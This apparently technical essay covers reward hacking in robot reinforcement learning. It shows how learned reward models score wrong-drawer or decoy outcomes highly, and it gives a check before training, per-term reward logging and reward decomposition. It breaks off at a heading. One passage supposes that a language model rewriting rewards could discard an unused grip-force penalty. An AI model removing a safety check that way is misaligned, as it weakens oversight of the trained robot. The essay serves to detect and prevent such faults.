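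Robometer's published recipe applies a penalty at every step and ends the rollout once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, the estimate passed this threshold in 89 percent of wrong-object failures and only 73 percent of real successes. It also tended to pass the threshold earlier when the arm had opened the wrong drawer, which reduced the total step penalty.

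Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After Robometer training | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After control training | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 29 trials and the right one in 21. The gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the control is 14.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is uncertain. The rise in success after Robometer training is small enough to be due to chance.

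### Why the accuracy check passed

The accuracy check uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer reached 0.850 overall but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so wrong-object failures have a weight of 72/424, or 0.17:

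0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Here 0.914 is the AUROC against the other failures, which were easy to score low because the arm hardly moved any drawer. These failures carry most of the weight in the average, so the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. Something similar happened with a second starting policy and cabinet layout. Over all the rollouts from before and after training, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (AUROC 0.372), yet the overall AUROC was 0.813.

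To find the cause, Luo and colleagues kept the recorded images and changed the instruction. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score for opening either drawer fell below 0.02, so the model responds to the kind of task. When it was "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that had opened the top one 0.60. The scores depend on whether a drawer has opened and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness, even though its training data included videos with deliberately mismatched instructions.

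### Which outcomes become more common

It may seem odd that training increased wrong-object failures when successes scored slightly higher. The explanation starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀ be the starting policy, π the trained policy and r(τ) the score of a rollout τ. Training maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π, π₀).

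The first term is the policy's average score. The second is a measure of how much the distribution of its rollouts has changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. A large β means weak optimisation. This problem has an exact solution:

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rollout keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

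Now group the rollouts by outcome. Let p₀(c) be the original share of outcome c, r̄(c) its average score, and r̄ the average score of all rollouts. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

p₀(c) × (1 + (r̄(c) − r̄)/β).

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. It doesn't need to score higher than success. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all rollouts averaged 0.32. With β = 2, the formula gives:

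| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Other failure | about 0.18 | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common after training, while rollouts in which little happens become less common. Luo and colleagues saw this when they compared results on the same test layouts before and after training from the second starting policy. Across five runs, 302 of the other failures turned into successes and 189 turned into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes.

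The formula predicts the size of changes less reliably. Luo and colleagues reweighted the first policy's original rollouts until their average score had risen by as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, but the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Training also produces new behaviours, whereas reweighting only changes how often existing ones occur.

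Under strong optimisation, which outcome has the highest scores matters more than the averages. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector to choose its starting noise from 24 fixed patterns. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer watching the success rate would have noticed this collapse, but the milder version is harder to notice because the success rate improves.

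### Outcomes that compete with each other

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, but this isn't true of every task. In a second task, the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, whatever its colour. If training makes it favour one position, it will stack whichever cube is there more often and the other less often. Stacks of the decoy therefore replace stacks of the target, or the reverse, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of those two outcomes.

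Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. With a decoy of nearly the same red in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that decoy stacks would increase, and the rate rose from 20 to 69 percent of rollouts. After swapping the cubes, they predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18 percent to zero. They also correctly predicted no increase in a third arrangement, where the policy trained with both a near-red and a blue decoy. Task success reached at least 84 percent in the last two arrangements, so the policy learned the task well from the same flawed reward when the position bias happened to favour the target.

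After the swap, decoy stacks still averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all rollouts. Comparing them with that average, as in the drawer task, would have led to the wrong prediction that they would increase.

### A check before training

The calculation uses only rollouts of the starting policy, so a team can do it before any training. Luo and colleagues give four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation layouts.
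2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

This check took 120 to 512 rollouts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels automatically. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos from one batch, which is much less work than labelling everything the policy does in training. The physical Franka trials suggest that the check also works on real images. In those trials, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's rollouts.

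The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies. Two of the studies used a modified Robometer reward, which scores images re-rendered so that objects not named in the instruction are back in their original places. The comparison score is the average over all rollouts for the drawer task and over target stacks for the stacking task.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
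|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (after training) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (after training) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
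| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered images | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

(The small rise with re-rendered images on the drawer counts as no increase because the control rose by the same amount.)

Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training, and guessing would get seven yes-or-no predictions right only once in 128 attempts. However, the studies aren't independent, because they come from one preprint, cover two tasks, and share starting policies and reward models. The second drawer policy had also already trained on both Robometer and RoboReward-8B.

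The check also has limits that more studies wouldn't remove. The team has to think of the failure in advance, because if it labels rollouts only as success or failure, it gets no average score for opening the wrong drawer. The starting policy also has to produce the failure often enough to measure. If it opens the wrong drawer once in 500 rollouts, that one score is a poor estimate of the average, and if it never does, there is nothing to score. A team could instead stage the failure, for instance by steering the arm to the wrong drawer by hand and scoring the video. That would show whether the reward model scores the failure highly, but not whether the policy is likely to learn it.

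When the check flags a reward, training less isn't much of a remedy, because it limits the improvement along with the harm. In training from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points after ten updates. The increases were 2.0 and 3.1 points after twenty updates, and 3.8 and 8.4 points after forty.

### Rewording the instruction

A reward model's score should change when the instruction names a different drawer, but not when the instruction is only reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested the effect of rewording with 2,390 robot trajectories and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. In their opening example, the same video receives opposite scores, 1 and 5, for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

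A model's scores counted as contradictory if it gave a trajectory 1 or 2 under one paraphrase of the instruction and 4 or 5 under another. When the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or the other way round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores on 61 percent of trajectories and Llama 4 Scout on 56 percent. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. The two RoboReward models gave contradictory scores on only 3 to 11 percent of trajectories, depending on the type of paraphrase. The benchmark takes its videos from the same collections that supplied the RoboReward models' training data, which may account for some of their advantage.

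When Jeung and colleagues used the models to pick the best of several recorded trajectories, models with fewer contradictions picked better ones, even when their average errors were similar. In training, a team normally uses one fixed wording, so the policy wouldn't receive contradictory scores. It would learn from whatever errors that wording produces, and the team might never find out that another wording was better.

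Steady scores across paraphrases don't prove that a reward model is good, because a model that ignored the instruction completely would also produce them. RoboReward-8B was among the steadiest models in this test, yet in the drawer experiment its scores barely depended on which drawer the instruction named. Scoring one batch of videos with several paraphrases and a few deliberately wrong instructions tests both steadiness and sensitivity to the instruction with little effort.

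### Success detected too early

A reward model can also identify the right object but report success at the wrong time. Gumbsch and colleagues used an untuned vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. A policy trained on these judgements collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

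Their remedy also works as a test. They take a few demonstrations, cut each one off at every step, and label each clip according to whether the task was complete by then. Five demonstrations of 100 steps give 500 clips, most of them unfinished attempts that look increasingly like success. A second vision-language model then rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps the new version if it improves

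(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly).

The small weight reflects how damaging false successes are in training, but it also makes the score a flawed proxy for usefulness. An instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, while a far more useful one that recognises every success and wrongly accepts 2 percent of unfinished clips scores 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovers once it finds an instruction that rejects everything, so they repeat it from several starting points with different models.

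Testing a learned reward on clips from correct demonstrations can reveal that it gives high reward too early. The demonstrator never opens the wrong drawer, so these clips can't reveal whether the reward is also high for opening that drawer.

### Success that happens only in a predicted video

Some teams use a trained network for the simulator as well as the reward. This network, called a world model, predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next actions. A policy can then practise in predicted video, which reduces wear on the robot. This adds another way to earn false reward, because if the world model wrongly predicts a successful grasp, even a perfectly accurate reward model will give it a high score.

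*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) found that world models trained on human demonstrations often predict success when given the actions from a failed attempt, an error the paper calls "hallucinated success". Demonstrations consist mostly of successes, so the models have seen few missed grasps, slips or collisions. A policy trained inside such a model began to exploit the mistaken predictions, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

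Yin and colleagues instead let a robot play with objects for 30 hours, largely unsupervised, which produced many more failures to learn from. Training policies in the resulting world model raised their success rate on the real robot by up to 65 percent. Across 18 other policies, the world model's predicted success rates agreed closely with those measured on the robot (correlation 0.88). Before training a policy in a world model, a team can run a smaller version of this comparison by replaying the actions from recorded failures in the model and checking that the predicted videos also end in failure.

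## Recording and reading each reward component

A training program usually plots the average return. Because the return is a sum of reward components, it can rise while the policy gets worse at the task, and the curve doesn't show which component grew. A reward ledger records each component separately, in raw and weighted form, for every step and rollout, alongside measurements of what physically happened. Robotics software usually calls this practice per-term logging. For example, Renforce Dynamics documents a reward manager with a property that returns "individual reward terms for logging".

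### Two checkpoints of the same arm

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot arm trains on a block-and-bin task in rollouts of at most 200 steps, which end early if the arm succeeds. To compare two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from different points in training), an engineer runs many rollouts of each and averages the undiscounted sum of each reward component.

| Component | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Change |
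|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 30 | 70 | +40 |
| Grasp | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| Lift | 8 | 1 | −7 |
| Success bonus | 6 | 0.5 | −5.5 |
| Effort penalty | −4 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 52 | 73 | +21 |
| Successful rollouts | 60% | 5% | −55 points |

The return rose by 40 percent, but the arm has almost stopped putting the block in the bin. An engineer who kept the checkpoint with the highest return would keep B. The components show that the gain came from reach, which rose by 40, while grasping, lifting and the success bonus fell by a combined 20.5.

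Longer rollouts explain part of the rise in the reach total. Suppose successful rollouts last 50 steps on average and the rest run to the limit. The average length is then 110 steps at checkpoint A and 192.5 at checkpoint B, so reach per step rose from 0.27 to 0.36. At the old rate, the extra steps alone would have added 22.5 to the reach total, so more than half of the gain came from more rollouts failing to finish. Effort per step fell by nearly two-thirds, which is consistent with an arm that has settled near the block and hardly moves.

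The engineer can also sort checkpoint A's rollouts by outcome. Suppose the successes average a return of 48 and the failures 58, which gives the overall average of 52. A success gets the bonus of 10 but only 20 from reach before the rollout ends, while a failure gets 45 from reach. Failures therefore already had a higher return than successes at checkpoint A, even though the arm still succeeded most of the time. Of the three causes of hovering, this points to a success reward that is too small, which showing the arm more successes would not fix.

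These sums don't show what the arm is doing. If the reach term is 1 − tanh(d/0.1), where d is the distance in metres from hand to block, an arm that stays 7.5 cm from the block earns about 0.36 per step. An arm that touches the block for 36 percent of the steps and stays far away for the rest earns the same on average. The two behaviours need different fixes, and telling them apart requires the recorded distances or a video.

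### The fields and what each is for

The table shows one possible set of entries for the arm, some of them for a single step and some for a whole rollout.

| Field | Example entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value in physical units | Hand 7.5 cm from the block | A person can check it against a video |
| Weight | 1.0 | The training program may change it partway through |
| Weighted contribution | 0.36 | It is what the term added to the total |
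| Total before processing | 0.35 | It should equal the sum of the contributions |
| Training reward, after clipping and normalising | 0.35 | It is the number the learner received |
| Outcome predicates | Block in bin: no | They test the task without using the reward |
| Behaviour limits | Peak grip force 31 N, limit 20 N | The return can rise while the arm breaks them |
| Reason the rollout ended | Time limit | A fall and a time-out can have the same return |
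| Reward-code version | Commit number and settings file | Totals from different rewards aren't comparable |

Reward weights need their own entry because they can change during training. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.curriculums* includes a function that does this. If a schedule raised the reach weight from 1 to 2.33 between the two checkpoints, the weighted reach reward would rise from 30 to 70 with no change in behaviour.

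Recording the total reward before and after processing shows how much the processing changed it. Suppose a legged robot is penalised 40 for slamming its foot down, but its program clips negative step totals to zero. If the robot earns 0.6 on each of 200 steps and slams its foot once, its reward components add up to 80, but the learner receives 119.4. Clipping removed 39.4 of the penalty, and a log of the training reward alone would not show this. Normalising can also hide changes in the reward. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, so if the reward and its spread both double, the training reward looks flat.

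The ledger should also record why each rollout ended. Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates a cut-off at a time limit from a "terminated" signal that comes from the task itself. Without this distinction, a fall and a time-out would look alike in a list of finished rollouts. Even a specific penalty for terminations can be ambiguous. The termination function in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* adds up all the conditions that ended the rollout, apart from time-outs, and returns 2 if two of them hold at once. With a weight of −10, an average contribution of −10 could mean that every rollout ended with one violation, or that half of them ended with two. The ledger should therefore name each condition that ended a rollout.

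*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the version of the reward belongs in the record. The system uses language models to redesign a simulated robot's body and its reward together, so each round produces policies trained on different rewards. The reward code returns named diagnostic terms alongside the training reward, and every score in the shared record links to the body, reward and checkpoint files used to produce it. The system chooses between candidates with a fixed measure based on distance from the starting point. The training reward would be unsuitable for this because a candidate could score higher simply because its reward function gives larger values.

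A complete ledger can get large. If Bora's training run of 660 million steps had recorded 20 four-byte numbers per step, the file would have been about 53 gigabytes. A reasonable compromise is to keep a summary of every rollout, and step-by-step entries for a random sample of rollouts and for every rollout that broke a behaviour limit.

### What common software records by default

Gymnasium's standard recording tool keeps much less than this. At the end of a rollout, it adds the cumulative reward, the length and the elapsed time to the step's output. For the invented arm, the reward would rise from 52 at checkpoint A to 73 at checkpoint B, and the length from 110 to 192.5. An engineer who knew that success ends a rollout might find the longer rollouts suspicious. For a walking robot, where longer rollouts usually mean fewer falls, the same change would look like an improvement.

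Recording every rollout isn't practical, so Gymnasium's *Recording Agents* explains how to save videos at intervals during training. The videos can show a hovering arm, but someone has to watch them to notice it.

Other general-purpose tools have similar defaults. The episode-sum tool in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library adds up only the "reward" entry unless the user names others. The *Monitor Wrapper* in Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of learning algorithms, logs reward, length and time, and can also copy named fields from the environment's output. It copies their values from the last step of the rollout, so the environment must keep a running sum of the reach reward if the user wants to log the total.

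Robotics frameworks go further and log each reward term by default. Isaac Lab's reward manager computes the reward from separately configured terms, keeps a running sum of each term's weighted contribution, and reports the averages as rollouts end. The documentation for mjlab (mujocolab), a framework with a similar design, describes the same practice, with log entries such as "Episode_Reward" followed by the term's name. Either log would have shown the invented arm's reach reward rising and its grasping reward falling, though these defaults still leave gaps.

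Dividing reward sums by the length of the rollout can reverse the apparent result. According to mujocolab, the program always divides the sums by the episode duration, which gives a reward rate. The arm's return rose by 40 percent from checkpoint A to checkpoint B, but dividing its average totals by its average rollout lengths gives 0.47 per step at A and 0.38 at B, a fall of 20 percent. Dividing by the maximum length of 200 steps instead preserves the 40 percent rise. Anyone reading such a log therefore has to find out which length the program uses.

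By default, mjlab also multiplies every term by the duration of a step, so that a task simulated at 50 steps a second has the same expected return as one at 200. This works for terms that apply at every step, but a one-off success bonus with a weight of 10 adds 0.2 at 50 steps a second and only 0.05 at 200. Raising the rate from 50 to 200 would therefore cut the bonus to a quarter of its value relative to the reach reward, even if neither weight changed.

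Logs can also lack the raw value of each reward term. The mjlab notes in neverorfrog's *task layer* reproduce code in which the manager multiplies each term by its weight and the step duration before adding it to the log. The manager also skips any term whose weight is zero, and LeggedGym-Ex removes such terms entirely. An engineer might set a weight to zero to watch a quantity without rewarding it, but the quantity would then disappear from the log as well.

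mjlab has a separate facility for this purpose. mujocolab describes unweighted metrics, such as contact force, that appear in the log beside the rewards. The program reports either the average over the rollout or the value at the last step, and the documentation recommends the last step for yes-or-no measures of success. Neither option records a peak. A single blow of 400 newtons in a 200-step rollout raises the average contact force by only 2 newtons, so an arm that broke the 10-newton limit on hard knocks could look gentle. The metric itself would have to keep the largest force so far, which the program could then report at the last step.

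Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.recorder_manager* contains a recorder, separate from the reward manager, that can write step-by-step records of rollouts to HDF5, a file format for large numerical datasets. A team could use it to store the reward components, the outcomes and the robot's physical state together, but would still have to choose which measurements to record and write the outcome predicates itself.

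### Patterns that call for a test

A ledger is most useful for choosing what to test next. The same pattern often has both a harmless and a harmful explanation.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One term supplies most of the total | It pays on every step; its units are much larger than the others'; every policy receives it | Compare its value in successes and failures, then retrain with the term capped |
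| The total rises while the raw task reward falls | Shaping pays more than the task; rollouts last longer | Divide by rollout length, and compare the returns of successes and failures |
| A term stays at its maximum | The policy has mastered that part; the term measures the wrong thing; a sensor is stuck | Check the raw value against a second measurement and a video |
| A penalty barely changes the total | The policy behaves well; the weight is too small; violations are brief | Find the peak violation, and calculate what it cost and what it gained |
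| The totals before and after clipping differ | Clipping has cancelled a penalty | Inspect the steps with the largest difference |
| A contribution jumps but its raw value doesn't | The weight or the reward code has changed | Compare the recorded weights and versions |

A reward term at its maximum can be mistaken for success. The grasping term would have been misleading in this way when Popov and colleagues' arm flipped its brick over. A term close to its maximum can also mislead. For example, a humanoid that creeps forward when it should stand still loses very little of its velocity reward, but the drift is visible in its recorded position.

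To judge whether a penalty is large enough, an engineer has to compare it with the reward gained by breaking the limit. Suppose the arm loses 0.001 points per step for each newton of grip force above 20. Gripping at 60 newtons for 100 steps loses 4 points. If the firmer grip raises the success rate from 50 to 95 percent, and each success earns 10 points, it gains 4.5 points on average. Crushing the block then increases the expected total reward by 0.5 points, even though the penalty is recorded and works as written.

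The size of a component doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. If every rollout lasts exactly 200 steps and the reward includes a constant 0.5 per step, the constant adds 100 to every policy's return. It may be the largest component, but it has no effect on which policy is best. A small term can strongly affect behaviour if it differs between the actions available at a decisive moment.

A change in a reward component may be a result of the problem rather than its cause. If a simulator update made the block too slippery to grasp, the arm in our example might also spend longer beside it, so the reach reward would rise while grasping fell. An engineer can test whether a reward term is the cause by changing only that term and retraining with several random seeds. If capping the reach reward restores the success rate, that reward was probably the cause. If the arm still can't grasp the block,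 the engineer should check the gripper, the simulator or the learning algorithm.

The ledger also can't show a fault that none of its entries measures. Bora's humanoid held its waist at a joint limit without affecting any reward term, and a package the robot threw can end up the same distance from its goal as one it pushed. Adding outcome predicates and behaviour limits exposes more faults, but only those that somebody thought to measure.

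Reading each reward component separately is useful outside robotics too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training language models, recommends first checking the reward components and auditing the behaviour when the reward rises but evaluation results fall.

### An automatic warning and its false alarms

Nobody can study a table for every checkpoint of every run, so it is tempting to let a program compare reward with success. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested a simple rule of this kind. In their system, a language model writes the shaping reward for a small puzzle in a grid world. An agent trains on it with PPO for a trial run of 500 rollouts, and the program warns of possible reward hacking if

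mean shaped reward > 0.5 and success rate < 0.2.

The language model then receives its own code, the two numbers and any warning, and writes a new version. It can revise the code up to three times before the full training run. Wang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking.

The rule suits a fault called reward flooding, in which a small reward on every step outweighs the reward for the task. In the DoorKey-8×8 puzzle, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 26 forward steps exceed the rule's threshold of 0.5. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the puzzle in only about 5 percent of rollouts.

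In another run on the same puzzle, the first version of the reward gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so 25 steps of holding it matched the one-off bonus of 0.25 for opening the door. The agent succeeded in 29 percent of its trial rollouts, too often to set off the warning. The language model removed the per-step reward anyway, and after further revisions the success rate reached 99 percent. A record of each component would have shown the total reward for holding the key growing with the length of the rollout, whatever the success rate.

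For the invented arm, the rule would correctly flag checkpoint B and pass checkpoint A. It would also flag an arm early in healthy training that had learned to reach for the block but not yet to grasp it. Both arms have a high shaped reward and few successes, but the arm at checkpoint B has lost a skill that the other hasn't acquired yet. A warning that compared the success rate with its best earlier value could tell them apart, although it would miss a policy that hacked its reward from the start.

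The rule can also miss harmful behaviour in a policy that often succeeds. After training on Robometer's scores, the simulated drawer-opening arm succeeded in about 27 percent of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer almost as often. Its success rate would have prevented a warning.

To measure the effect of false alarms, Wang and colleagues removed the rule and reran the whole system with three random seeds for each puzzle. Success rose from 71 to 100 percent on KeyCorridor, another puzzle with a key and a locked door. They suggest that the rule had been prompting the language model to change rewards that were working. They kept the rule, partly as "a modest UnlockPickup safeguard", although removing it slightly raised success on that puzzle, from 21 to 25 percent.

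The evidence of harm from false alarms is weaker than the jump on KeyCorridor suggests. The system had another rule, for training that had stopped improving, which could operate only after 1,000 rollouts and so could never fire in a trial of 500. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed this inactive rule, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71 to 18 percent. Chance differences between runs must have caused that 53-point drop, so they could easily have caused the 29-point rise too.

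Changing the thresholds gave equally unclear results. Raising the reward threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 increased the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 from 80 to 94 and then to 99 percent. On KeyCorridor, the same changes lowered it from 74 to 53 and then to 48 percent. If false alarms were the main problem on KeyCorridor, a higher threshold should have helped. Each setting had at most five seeds, and most of the KeyCorridor results varied by about 40 points between seeds. Wang and colleagues don't present any of the thresholds as universal.

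They also tested how much the warnings contributed by comparing versions of the prompt. The language model always received the success rate and the mean reward. One version added a standing list of common mistakes, and the full version added both the list and the warnings. Most results used ten seeds.

| What the language model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
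| The numbers and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the list accounted for most of the improvement over the numbers alone. On both puzzles, the further gain from the warnings could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, three language models received the full list and a complete description of the programming interface before writing their first reward. Revising that reward after a trial run gave no statistically reliable improvement for any of the six model-puzzle pairs once Wang and colleagues had corrected for multiple comparisons. These results are evidence that telling a reward designer about common mistakes helps, but they don't establish that the automatic warnings help.

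The rule failed on walking and running tasks. The simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, had no test of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every policy, while ordinary rewards reached about 2,000. This combination triggered the warning after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues switched the rule off for these tasks and replaced it with one that compares the first and second halves of the trial run. The new rule warns if the return falls by more than 10 percent or changes by less than 5 percent. This change stopped the false alarms but did not produce a reliable improvement in the return. The new rule also can't detect the problem the original was for, since the return usually rises as a policy learns to exploit its reward. A better remedy would be to give the walking robot an outcome predicate,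 such as covering a set distance while upright, so that the program could compare reward with success again.

### Sending the components back to a language model

Wang and colleagues' rule uses only two numbers. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system that also has a language model write reward code, gives the model much more information about the reward. The generated code must return each component as well as the total. While a policy trains, the program records the average value of every component at regular intervals, along with the success rate or another measure of task performance. It then gives the language model these records as text, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each series, and asks for a better reward.

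The prompt includes advice on reading the numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, the learner probably can't improve it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or discard it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down. Eureka repeats this over several rounds, with many candidate rewards in each, and keeps the one that does best on the task measure.

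When Ma and colleagues gave the language model only the task measure, without the component records, the average normalised score fell by about 29 percent. The records therefore helped the search find rewards that led to better scores, but the test did not measure whether they helped detect unacceptable behaviour.

Some of the advice could remove a safeguard. A penalty for excessive grip force may stay at zero throughout training because the arm never grips too hard. In the summary, this penalty looks the same as a component that the learner can't improve, so a model that followed the advice might discard it. Training would then no longer penalize the next policy for gripping too hard. Recording the raw grip force would show whether the arm ever came close to the limit.

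### Splitting the expected return

The ledger records rewards that the policy has already received. It doesn't show what the policy's value estimate predicts at the moment of choosing an action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting that prediction by component. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Because the return is a sum of components, the expectation splits in the same way:

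Q(s, a) = Q_reach(s, a) + Q_grasp(s, a) + Q_lift(s, a) + Q_success(s, a) + Q_effort(s, a).

The learner trains a separate estimate of future reward for each component. All the estimates must be based on the same future behaviour, which in this method means always taking the action with the highest total. If the reach estimate were based on the arm doing whatever is best for reaching, and the grasp estimate on the arm doing whatever is best for grasping, they would describe different policies and would not add up to the right total.

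Suppose the invented arm at checkpoint B is just above the block and can either stay there or descend to grasp it. The estimates might be as follows.

| Component | Stay | Descend | Stay minus descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 55 | 38 | +17 |
| Grasp | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Lift | 0.5 | 4 | −3.5 |
| Success bonus | 0.3 | 3 | −2.7 |
| Effort penalty | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Total | 56.8 | 51 | +5.8 |

The last column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. The expected return is 5.8 higher for staying. Its disadvantages add up to 13.2, and the reach advantage of 17 outweighs them even without the advantage from lower effort. They call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages a minimal sufficient explanation, and here that set contains only reach.

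The table compares two actions in the same situation, which the ledger's totals can't do. For example, the constant reward of 0.5 per step would add the same amount to both columns and cancel out if the rollout length were fixed. The table also suggests reducing the reach weight as an experiment. If the other figures stayed the same, a reduction of more than about a third would make descending the better choice.

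However, the other figures would change after retraining. The estimate of 3 for the success bonus reflects a policy that seldom succeeds after it descends, and it would rise if the policy improved. The estimates also come from a trained network and may be wrong, especially for actions that the policy has almost stopped taking. In PPO, a team could split the value and advantage estimates by component in the same way, as long as it did so before any clipping of the total reward. If the program raises a negative total to zero, the components no longer add up to the reward the learner received.

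*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people benefit from seeing such a breakdown. In the study, 124 non-experts watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars for the expected reward of each type, another saw maps of what the agent's network was attending to, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent's decisions significantly better than the control group did. The study did not test whether engineers could use the components to find reward hacks. A more direct test would give engineers records from several training runs, some with a known exploit, and count how many exploits they found with and without the components.

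## Judging the trained policy by what it does

A record of reward components can help explain why a policy behaves as it does, but neither that record nor the return is enough to tell whether the policy is acceptable. Success rate is a better guide, though a policy can succeed in ways its designers would reject as soon as they saw a video.

### A waist held at its limit

The policy for Bora's simulated humanoid controls 11 joints, including one that turns the waist. For training on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on waist movement, because it came from the settings for a different robot, which turns with its hips. The new policy twisted the waist to its 45° limit and held it there on every step.

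Anyone who chose between the two policies by reward or fall rate would have picked the one with the twisted waist over the corrected one. In the training log, its reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and its fall rate was 2.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent. The rewards aren't strictly comparable, because correcting the policy meant changing the reward function, but a count of falls doesn't depend on that function.

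A joint that the reward ignores can still affect the return indirectly. For example, turning the waist might shift the robot's weight and make balancing slightly easier. If the total of these side effects rises with the waist angle across the joint's whole range, the return is highest at the end of the range, however gentle the slope. Suppose each radian of twist adds 0.1 to the reward. The full 45° is 0.785 radians, so it adds less than 0.08 to a total of 27. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward opposes it, so the waist keeps turning until it reaches the limit.

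A penalty of μq², where μ is its weight, moves the best angle to 0.1/(2μ) radians, or to the limit if that is smaller.

| Penalty weight μ | Best waist angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45° (the limit) |
| 0.05 | 45° (the formula gives 57°) |
| 0.1 | 29° |
| 1 | 3° |

A weak penalty can therefore leave the waist where it was. The argument also assumes that more twist always helps a little. If the side effect were greatest in the middle of the range, the waist would settle there, and an engineer might not notice a joint held at 20° for no reason. Bora eventually gave the policy a target waist angle and rewarded it for matching that angle.

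The block-and-bin specification requires joints to stay at least 5° from their stops, a test this humanoid would have failed immediately. The test requires only joint angles, which any simulator can supply.

### Delivering a package by throwing it

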